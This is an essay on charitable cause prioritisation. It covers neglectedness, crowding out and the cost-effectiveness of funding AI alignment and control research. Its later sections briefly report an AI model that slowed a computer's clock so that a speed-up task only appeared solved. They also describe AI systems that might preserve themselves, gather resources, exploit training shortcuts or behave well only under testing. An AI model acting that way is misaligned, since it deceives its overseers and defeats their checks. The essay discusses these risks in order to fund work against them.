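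How long neglect lasts may also depend on its cause. Another Forum user argues that neglect caused by a lack of empathy is more stable than neglect caused by bad reasoning, because people benefit from correcting their mistakes about threats to themselves. If so, a donor concerned about a misjudged threat might do the most good by persuading others to take it seriously, while one who wants to help animals or distant people might do better to fund the work directly.

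### A defence of diminishing returns

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* also questioned whether returns to charity diminish. A commenter replied at length, relying partly on Cotton-Barratt's models and on the falling productivity of research. The commenter also argued that overall returns can diminish even if each project's own returns are constant or increasing. This happens if projects differ widely in cost-effectiveness, each can absorb only a limited amount of money, and a funder starts with the best and works down. The commenter cited Ord's work on global health as an example.

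On this view, effective altruism has so far mostly picked easy opportunities in areas that couldn't absorb huge sums. As it grows, returns in those areas should fall until the better choice is programmes that can absorb much more money at a steady return, such as cash transfers to poor households.

For politics, the commenter cited research on lobbying and campaign finance. The post's author objected that the lobbying research found more influence on issues that get little public attention, which doesn't show that a second dollar on the same issue does less than the first. That is true, but a donor choosing between issues wants to know how the issues compare. The weakness of the lobbying evidence is that public attention isn't the same as spending.

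None of this answers the point about informed funders, which assumes diminishing returns. If returns increased without limit, informed funders would put all their money into one cause instead of spreading it across causes until returns were equal. The commenter agreed with the post that donors should look for causes that are neglected for reasons other than their impact, and said that people who use the heuristic well already ask about those reasons.

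### When other funders react

Crowding in happens when one funder's spending causes others to spend more on the same problem, and crowding out when it causes them to spend less. Money is fungible if whoever holds it can move it from one use to another. For example, a donor might pay for a vaccine programme that a charity would have run anyway. If the charity uses the money it saves to renovate its offices, the donor has in effect paid for the renovation.

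If others change their spending on the problem by *c* dollars for each dollar given, then

good done per dollar given = marginal return × (1 + *c*)

This calculation leaves out the good the other funders' money would do elsewhere. If that money would do *v* of good per dollar, the donor should subtract *cv*, which increases the total when *c* is negative. The table shows the effect of a $1 million gift when the marginal return is $8 per dollar and *v* is $3.

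| How others respond | *c* | Extra money for the problem | Good done on the problem | Good done overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They withdraw $750,000 | −0.75 | $250,000 | $2 million | $4.25 million |
| They do nothing | 0 | $1 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| They add $600,000 | 0.6 | $1.6 million | $12.8 million | $11 million |

If the other funders share the donor's values and have already equalised returns across problems, *v* equals the marginal return, so crowding out loses no value, though it could be almost complete. Suppose these funders have a fixed total budget, face logarithmic returns and spend 1% of their money on one problem. For each dollar an outside donor gives to that problem, they can restore equal returns by moving 99 cents of their own money to other problems.

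This is a difficulty for Christiano's argument. A donor who values that problem ten times as much as the others do hopes for ten times the usual return. If the others rebalance fully, only one cent of each dollar adds to spending on that problem and the other 99 cents buy ordinary goods, so the donor gets 1.09 times the usual return. The argument works only if other funders don't notice the gift or don't adjust to it.

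Other funders can't withdraw money they aren't spending, however. If they give a cause $1 million a year and a donor adds $3 million, crowding out can offset at most a third of the donor's contribution. This gives very neglected causes an advantage that has nothing to do with diminishing returns. Feng also suggests that a gift to an obscure cause may bring it to other donors' attention, whereas a gift to a well-funded one probably won't.

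### Evidence from charities

In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (2011), Andreoni and Payne studied government grants to 8,062 American charities, using tax returns from 1985 to 2002. Most of the charities provided social services, housing, food or similar help. In a simple comparison, a charity's donations rise slightly when it gets a larger grant. But an event such as a hurricane can increase both, so Andreoni and Payne used changes in grants predicted by the seniority of each state's members of Congress.

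With this method, each extra dollar of grants reduced private donations by 76 cents. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 cents to $1.34. It also ranges from 55 cents to $1.26 depending on which kinds of charity are included.

In the main estimate, donations fell entirely because charities cut their fundraising. They spent 14 cents less on it for each dollar of grants, and a dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.60, so this alone would have reduced donations by about 80 cents. Donors responded directly to the grants by giving 4 cents more. After adding back the money saved on fundraising, a charity had 38 cents more to spend for each dollar of grants.

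Crowding out across a whole problem is probably smaller than 76 cents, because some of the people a charity stops asking may give to another charity working on the same problem. Private gifts may also have different effects from government grants. A donor could ask a charity to keep up its fundraising, much as Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments require charities to match part of a grant with new donations.

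*Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni, 2019) reviews two related studies with opposite results. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, crowding out was close to 100%, again mainly because the charities raised less, although people who gave directly gave more. In Britain, Andreoni, Payne and Smith examined over 5,000 applications for lottery grants of more than £60,000. A panel scored the applications but sometimes funded a charity with a lower score than one it rejected, so the researchers could compare how incomes changed at similar charities with and without grants. The grants didn't simply replace other income, and the data pointed to crowding in. This effect was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year and lasted well beyond the year of the grant.

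The purpose of the money may explain the difference. Charities raising money for their usual work tend to set a target for the year and stop when they reach it, so a grant replaces donations. The British applicants mostly wanted to start distinct new activities. A large early gift to such a project can assure other donors that it will go ahead, and winning a competition may persuade them that the charity is good. Neither effect depends on the problem being neglected, but both are more likely to matter for an organisation that few donors have heard of.

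### Evidence from research

Government research funding could crowd out private research if both compete for the same few engineers. It could also increase private research by paying for laboratories that firms can use for their own projects or by producing discoveries that firms want to develop.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this on defence research, using data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, so the researchers predicted each industry's defence funding from changes in national military research spending and the industry's usual share of it. These changes often follow wars, elections or terrorist attacks, and affect aerospace far more than textiles.

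They found that government research funding crowded in private funding. When government funding for an industry or firm rose by 10%, private research spending there rose by 5–6%. In American aerospace in 2002, for example, they estimate that $3.0 billion of defence research led to another $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. Some of the extra private spending may have gone on higher pay for scarce engineers, so the amount of research may have risen by less than the spending did.

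Defence research is one of the largest items of public research spending, so crowding in isn't limited to neglected problems. Moretti and colleagues caution that their results don't mean that defence research is the best way for a government to encourage private research.

Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied much smaller grants from the US Department of Energy to firms developing new technology. Officials ranked the applicants, and Howell compared firms just above and just below the cut-off, using data from 1995 to 2013. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19% in an earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014). At $150,000 per grant, producing one more firm with venture capital takes about $1.7 million in grants. If the average firm raises more than that, investors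 add more than a dollar for each dollar of grants, though some of their money might otherwise have gone to rival energy firms.

The effect was larger for firms that were short of money. Howell doubts that the grant worked by convincing investors of a firm's quality, which is one explanation for crowding in among charities.

Firms that won an early-stage grant could apply for another $1 million. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a later NBER account of her research, that these larger grants had no measurable effect beyond a small increase in highly cited patents. This fits the idea that the first money matters most, but nearly 40% of the early winners didn't apply again, and she found signs that the firms that did apply were the weaker ones.

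In a presentation for the National Academies, Howell described an older study by Wallsten of the same federal programme. It compared 367 winners with 90 rejected firms from 1990–1992 and found, unlike Howell's study, that the grants crowded out firms' own research. Howell's comparison is more convincing because firms close to the cut-off are more alike than winners and losers in general.

### When a donor can ignore the response

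Cotton-Barratt assumed "unresponsive funding", meaning that until someone solves the problem, other people's future spending doesn't depend on what the donor does. He knew that a donation could instead attract other funding (crowding in) or displace it (crowding out). He expected little response in the very short term, perhaps some crowding in after that, and perhaps crowding out in the long run as other funders adjust to lower returns. The order of these effects matters as well as their total. If a gift attracts another dollar after five years and displaces one after 20, the two effects cancel out in total spending, but cumulative spending is a dollar higher for the 15 years in between, so the problem may be solved sooner.

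He thought the assumption was approximately correct and hoped to find data to test it. The estimates for American charities and for aerospace give values of *c* from about −0.76 to 0.64. The same gift would therefore do nearly seven times as much good at one end of this range as at the other, not counting the effects of other funders' money elsewhere. This difference is small compared with a thousandfold gap in funding, but it could determine the choice between causes whose budgets differ by a factor of 15 or 25.

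The assumption is most reasonable when many funders have set their budgets in advance and aren't watching what the donor does. A dollar for fusion won't change any government's research plans. But even a small gift can displace other donations, because a charity that stops fundraising when it reaches its target will stop a little sooner. The assumption is least reasonable when one large funder tops up an organisation to a fixed budget. In that case *c* is close to −1 and the donor is in effect giving money to the large funder, so the value of the gift depends on what that funder would do with it.

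## The case for funding alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Many people also include control research, which is work on safeguards that would prevent a disaster even if a system turned out to have the wrong goals.

The argument for funding this work has four steps:

1. People could lose control of very capable AI systems, which might lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Preventing that would be worth an enormous amount.
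2. Nobody knows how much effort a solution would take, even to within a factor of ten.
3. Few people have worked on the problem, and with little money.
4. When difficulty is that uncertain, the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem falls roughly as one over the effort so far. Extra effort on alignment therefore has a high expected value.

On the first step, 80,000 Hours points out that cutting the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point equals saving about 80 million lives, even ignoring future generations.

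Disagreement among informed people gives some support to the second step. According to 80,000 Hours, many people at AI companies expect to deal with the problem in the normal course of building their systems. Most of the safety community thinks a solution is possible but needs a lot of careful research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think it is close to impossible with current methods. A donor who gives some weight to each view has a very wide prior on how hard the problem is, including some probability that it will never be solved. Extra money matters mostly if the middle view is right, because on the first view the companies will solve the problem anyway and on the last nobody will.

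### What one more researcher might achieve

Most attempts to put numbers on this argument are about careers, but a donor can use them too, since donations pay for researchers.

In 2015, the Global Priorities Project put a calculator online that used a method of Cotton-Barratt's. It asked users for the total existential risk from highly capable AI, the size of the safety research community by the time such systems exist, and the share of bad outcomes that doubling that community would avert. In its simplest form,

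chance that one career averts catastrophe = risk × share averted by a doubling ÷ size of the community

The answer depends on the user's inputs. A 5% risk, a 7% share and 10,000 researchers give a chance of about 1 in 3 million. The calculator's creators expected results to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. They suggested that a career with much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance was probably a poor choice, because fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence humanity has over its future. Many other careers might meet this low threshold.

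The calculator correctly used the community's eventual size as the denominator, since the problem has a deadline. One user objected that early work is worth more per person, because some steps have to be done in sequence and adding people later can't speed them up. The reply was that this probably changes the answer by less than a factor of ten.

A 2022 career model put the research community's chance of averting disaster at 10% in cases where AI would otherwise be misaligned, then divided that by the expected number of researchers. A commenter noticed that this gives the average contribution, not the marginal one. With 1,000 researchers, the average is 100 in a million. If returns were logarithmic from the first researcher onwards, the first 500 would supply 90% of the benefit, and adding one more to the 1,000 would contribute only 14 in a million.

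The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of cumulative effort removes 5–10% of the remaining risk. With 1,000 people, that raises the marginal contribution back to between 74 and 152 in a million. But it also implies that the field removes much more risk in total, because going from one researcher to 1,000 takes about ten doublings, which would remove 40–65% of the risk.

In 2023, another set of models measured careers in "microdooms", where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of existential catastrophe. The logarithmic version assumed that 350 people were working on AI safety and that a workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, which made the next career worth 49 microdooms. The linear version assumed a 10-point reduction as the workforce grew from 350 to 10,000, and gave 10 microdooms. A third version credited the existing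 350 people with a 10-point reduction and assumed that a tenth of them did 90% of the good. It gave an average of 286 microdooms per person and a median of 31, but these are again shares of past achievement, which are weak evidence of what the next recruit would add.

One microdoom is equivalent to about 8,000 present lives, which would cost $40 million to save at $5,000 a life. A commenter responded with Karnofsky's argument that people shouldn't take such expected values literally. Estimates for health charities need heavy correction even though their results are much easier to check. This is a good reason to distrust a comparison that favors AI safety by a factor of five, but a weaker reason when the factor is in the thousands.

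### Seven per cent of the risk or seven percentage points

A calculator from 2026 used deliberately sceptical inputs. It put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 0.75%. A student graduating in 2029 would work for about 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrived, and in that time would do as much as an average researcher does in 1.7 years. The field's total was 15,000 researcher-years. The calculator counted only 30% of the student's work, because someone equally good might have taken the job. It assumed that 90 billion present and future people were at stake and valued each life at about $5,400, the adjusted cost of saving one through GiveWell's charities.

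The student adds 0.011% to the field's effort, or 0.00016 of a doubling. If each doubling reduces risk by 7%, then

0.75% × 7% × 0.00016 × 30% × 90 billion × $5,400 = about $12 million

The published answer was $13.6 million. The accompanying explanation gives 5% per doubling as the default, which would produce only about $9 million. The author gives 7% in a comment, which fits the published answer better.

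The 7% is relative, so a doubling reduces a risk of 0.75% to about 0.70%. A reduction of seven percentage points would be about nine times the whole risk. The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the person stays in the field long enough to raise its total effort by one part in 350, 1,000 or 5,000, and leaves out the discounts for inexperience and replaceability.

| Assumption | Field of 350 | Field of 1,000 | Field of 5,000 |
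|---|---|---|---|
| 7% relative, with a 0.75% risk | 2.2 in a million | 0.8 in a million | 0.16 in a million |
| 7% relative, with a 5% risk | 15 in a million | 5.2 in a million | 1.0 in a million |
| 7% relative, with a 25% risk | 75 in a million | 26 in a million | 5.2 in a million |
| 7 percentage points | 289 in a million | 101 in a million | 20 in a million |
| The 2023 logarithmic model | 50 in a million | 17 in a million | 3.5 in a million |

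The calculator assumed a field of about 1,100 people. If total effort scales with staff, its result of $13.6 million becomes about $15 million for a field of 1,000 and $3 million for a field of 5,000. These differences are smaller than the disagreement about risk. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while domain experts gave 3%. The calculator's author later found that the forecasting group credited with the 0.75% had said 25%. That correction alone would multiply the result by 33. The author left the figures unchanged and now offers them only as an example of what sceptical assumptions imply.

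Nobody has measured the 7%, and it is larger than it looks. If it had held since the first researcher, a field of 1,000 would already have halved the risk. Anyone who doubts that would need to either use a lower percentage or argue that early researchers laid the groundwork for later ones, in which case returns weren't logarithmic at first.

### How many people count

In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each. His totals were about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical staff grew by about 21% a year. 80,000 Hours cites this analysis for its figure of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control, although nearly half of McAleese's total is non-technical.

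The count has errors in both directions. It includes Apart Research twice, and a researcher at one of the listed centres said perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff worked on risks from advanced AI. Other readers thought it missed far more people than it wrongly included, because it covers self-described safety organisations and leaves out many academics, especially in China.

Conference papers give a rough idea of how large that gap might be. A language model classified 999 of the papers accepted by two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, or 8.3%, as AI safety. In 2019, the share at three such conferences was 0.3%. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. If staff numbers followed the same ratio, there would be nearly 4,000 technical researchers instead of 600, and about 4,400 people in the whole field. That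 is probably too high, since safety organisations publish much of their work outside conferences and some of the papers have little to do with catastrophe. Still, a donor could defend an estimate of either 1,000 or 5,000 people for the whole field.

Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest part of the field to count. McAleese estimated 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, similarly suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But *Have we already lost*, a pessimistic essay on the state of AI safety, claims that most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic. By McAleese's count, Anthropic has about 6% of the field's technical safety staff. The essay's claim may include talented people regardless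 of what they do at the company, while a donor should count only their alignment work.

### How much money there is

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable funding platform Manifund, has the best recent estimates of philanthropic money. The table adds them up.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
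| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Others | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

On these figures, funding more than tripled in a year. The totals are rough, because some money passes through two funders and the 2026 column includes plans. An earlier edition, *AI safety funder bulletin*, projected $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. Manifund lists about $530 million of Coefficient's grants for 2026 so far, and the OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI safety grants. If we count only the listed grants for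 Coefficient and nothing for the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 total is about $1.1 billion, still double the 2025 total.

Governments add much less through grants. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund that has raised £27 million and made its first 60 awards. About £5.6 million of that money came from OpenAI, according to its *Advancing independent research AI alignment*. AI companies and philanthropists also put over $10 million into a shared fund described in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Governments contribute more by employing researchers than through grants. McAleese lists about 50 technical researchers at UK AISI.

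Adding up what research organisations receive would count the same money again. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one safety organisation. Its supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are all already in Manifund's figures.

The companies don't publish what they spend on safety. At $1 million each, the 90 technical staff in McAleese's count would cost $90 million a year, but the computing power they use could easily cost more.

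### Whether alignment is still neglected

Those who think so usually compare spending on alignment with spending on AI development. 80,000 Hours compares its upper estimate of $1 billion for alignment and control with the hundreds of billions of dollars that investors put into more powerful AI each year. It also says work on AI risk gets less than 1% as much investment as global health. On that basis, and given the scale of the risk, it thinks working on AI risk could plausibly have 100 times the impact of working on the best global health programmes.

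However, AI safety no longer looks small compared with other causes that philanthropists fund. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 is more than four times what philanthropists spend on factory farming and almost twice the $1 billion that 80,000 Hours cites for pandemic prevention. Climate philanthropy is only three to five times larger. On 80,000 Hours' scale, the past year's growth alone lowers AI safety's neglectedness score by about one point.

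The comparison with AI investment doesn't by itself show that the next dollar for alignment does much good, because spending on AI development isn't effort on alignment. That spending matters only if it makes alignment harder or brings the deadline closer.

80,000 Hours accepts that AI risks have become less neglected, and asks whether some stranger issues are now as neglected as AI safety was around 2015. Its examples include how people should treat AI systems that might be conscious, and the possibility that economic competition could push humans aside even if every AI system did what its user wanted. Only tens of people work directly on preventing small groups from using AI to seize power. A donor who trusts the heuristic should take these alternatives seriously, though most are so new that nobody knows what a good project would look like.

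### Money that will come before the deadline

If alignment has to be solved before AI systems become dangerous, the donor should divide by everything people will spend by then. Suppose that happens at the end of 2032, and each doubling of total spending removes 7% of the risk. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today,

cost per life saved = total spending ÷ (0.105 × risk × 8 billion)

where 0.105 converts 7% per doubling into a marginal return. The table starts from the $2.4 billion that funders gave or expected to give in 2025 and 2026.

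| Philanthropic spending from 2027 to 2032 | Total since 2025 | Cost per life with a 0.75% risk | With a 5% risk | With a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 billion | $380 | $57 | $11 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | $13.5 billion | $2,150 | $320 | $64 |
| Grows by 50% a year | $60 billion | $9,600 | $1,430 | $290 |
| Stays level, plus $100 billion from AI fortunes | $114 billion | $18,000 | $2,700 | $540 |

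The last row is plausible. By one rough estimate, Anthropic's founders, employees and sympathetic investors have pledged or intend to donate $100–200 billion, although the founders' pledges aren't legally binding. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth around $220 billion. Much of this money may go to other causes or arrive after 2032.

The cheapest health programmes save a life for about $3,000. With a 5% risk, alignment research costs less than that per life saved in every row, though only just in the last. With a 0.75% risk, it costs less only if spending stops growing. A donor who also counts future people, using the calculator's figure of 90 billion, can divide all the costs by 11. Including the work of academics, governments and AI companies raises the costs. If that work made total effort five times as large, they would be five times as high.

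A donor who looks only at past spending is therefore using the first row, which makes alignment look 25 times as good as the third row does. Uncertainty about the date restores some of that difference, because the deadline might come before most of the money arrives.

### One problem or many

The box model treats alignment as one problem with one threshold. 80,000 Hours instead hopes that people can make many small safety improvements that together reduce the risk a lot. That is closer to the field model, and would let a donor see progress along the way. Returns are roughly logarithmic under either model.

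80,000 Hours also gives four reasons why alignment might fail. Developers can't directly specify the behaviour they want. Preserving themselves and gathering resources would help systems with long-term goals achieve those goals. Systems also find shortcuts that score well in training without doing the task, and they may behave well only during testing. If safety needs a separate solution to each problem, returns fall more slowly than 1/effort, as with any problem that has several necessary parts. But the four seem closely related, so one advance might help with all of them.

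Effort within the field is very uneven. Of the 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, which studies how models work internally, and 457 were about training methods for alignment. Only 9 were about control, and 5 were about models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave in order to study them. Control research often appears outside these conferences, so the true gap is smaller. But parts of the field may still be neglected even if alignment as a whole is crowded.

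80,000 Hours expects alignment to get harder as models become more capable, and the computing power that developers use to train them has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010. Extra effort has its usual value only if effort grows faster than difficulty. Technical staff grew by 21% a year and funding by about 230% in the latest year, so whether the field is catching up could depend on which measure of effort is used. Nobody knows how fast the difficulty grows, but it probably doesn't grow as fast as computing power, because some methods will still work on larger models.

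### Work that speeds up AI

Alignment research can make AI systems more useful as well as safer. One critic of the 2026 calculator believes much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which drew in money and sped up development. Another thinks even useless work does harm, because it distracts people or gives them false hope. Alexander Berger, who helped run Open Philanthropy, relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that concern about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, but didn't say whether Nielsen was right.

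The calculator's author proposed a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction is then 8%, only a fifth less than if the 10% reduction were certain. With chances of 55% and 45%, the expected reduction would be 1%. The critic replied that adjusting these numbers mattered less than having a theory of how past safety work went wrong and how to avoid repeating its mistakes.

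If cumulative alignment effort grows by 21% a year, it doubles every 3.6 years. An extra doubling of effort that also brings dangerous systems 3.6 years closer therefore leaves total effort at the deadline unchanged. If effort doubles every year, one year of acceleration is enough to cancel the benefit. Speeding up AI therefore does more harm when the field is growing fast, because each lost year would have added more work. This supports funding projects with little commercial use over those that mainly make products more reliable.

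### Whether the field can use the money

In the formulas, money buys research at a constant rate, which is doubtful when funding triples in a year. MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, reports that applications grow by 80% a year but the number of trained researchers who find positions grows by only 25%. Enough people want to do the work, but there may be too few organisations and senior researchers to employ them.

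Funders' recent experience is mixed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million, to 114 organisations. Manifund reports that the process caused confusion, delays and objections from some evaluators. A smaller fund for research on corrigibility, which means AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off, received more than 100 applications in its first round and funded eight, for a total of $132,000. Funders are therefore finding recipients for large sums, but we can't tell from these figures whether the last recipients were much worse than the first.

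Coefficient Giving has responded by asking for founders to start new organisations, with initial grants from $200,000 and later ones of $200 million or more. If these organisations take two or three years to become productive, money that arrives just before the deadline will buy little. Early money would then be worth more than the table of costs implies, because later dollars would add less to total effort.

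### AI agents as researchers

AI systems themselves could become a much larger source of effort. 80,000 Hours describes the hope that people can align today's relatively weak systems, use them to help design and monitor the next generation, and repeat this with each later generation. It calls this a scary plan but the best available if AI development continues. It also estimates that if AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer, the effective workforce on AI research would grow more than 100-fold.

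Suppose AI agents multiply the total effort on alignment by 100 before the deadline. If each doubling of effort removes 7% of the remaining risk, this removes 38% of the risk. One more human researcher whose work is interchangeable with the agents' then contributes about 160 times less, because that person adds a much smaller share to the total and less risk remains. A donor who expected this would have little reason to pay people for work that agents could soon do.

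The conclusion reverses for work that makes the agents more useful. If a person's test or research plan doubles the value of everything the agents do, it is worth as much as doubling the field. Such work has to come first, which is a reason to fund it early.

How much agents add also depends on whether people can check their results. Language models have proved open conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can verify each step, but most alignment research has no such check. 80,000 Hours describes how OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make a program run faster, slowed the computer's clock so that the program only appeared to speed up. An agent that treated alignment research the same way could produce many convincing results that didn't make anything safer. Counting its hours as effort would make the field look crowded even though hardly anyone had explored the problem.

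The agents may also go unused, because they need computing power that companies in a race will be tempted to spend on making AI more capable. Donors could pay for some of the computing power, or press the companies to set a share aside for safety.

### If there is no promising line of attack

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to AI risk is to stop building generally capable AI. McAleese lists MIRI's technical research as ending in 2024 and its advocacy as beginning that year.

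*Have we already lost* argues that ambitious technical research has largely not paid off. It names several agendas that aimed to solve substantial parts of alignment, including efforts to understand in detail how models work internally and to extract information a model contains but doesn't output. People still work on each of them, but none has had a massive success. This is weak evidence against a solution, because even if cumulative effort doubled twice, a 10% chance of success per doubling would leave an 81% chance of seeing no solution.

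A donor can account for this pessimism by lowering the chance that any solution exists. If there is only a 1 in 20 chance that research can help, the 7% per doubling becomes 0.35%. With a 5% risk and level spending, the cost per life rises from $320 to about $6,400, well above the health benchmark. But people who think alignment is nearly impossible usually think catastrophe is likely too. With a 90% risk, the cost falls back to about $360.

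Alignment research can thus look worthwhile even to a pessimist, but a pessimist might do more good by funding a campaign to slow AI down. If researchers can't solve the problem in time, delay would help more than further research. 80,000 Hours replies that research helps either way, because if the problem proves insoluble, people will find out sooner and have stronger grounds for a pause. This argument holds only if researchers can tell an insoluble problem from a hard one while there is still time to pause AI development.
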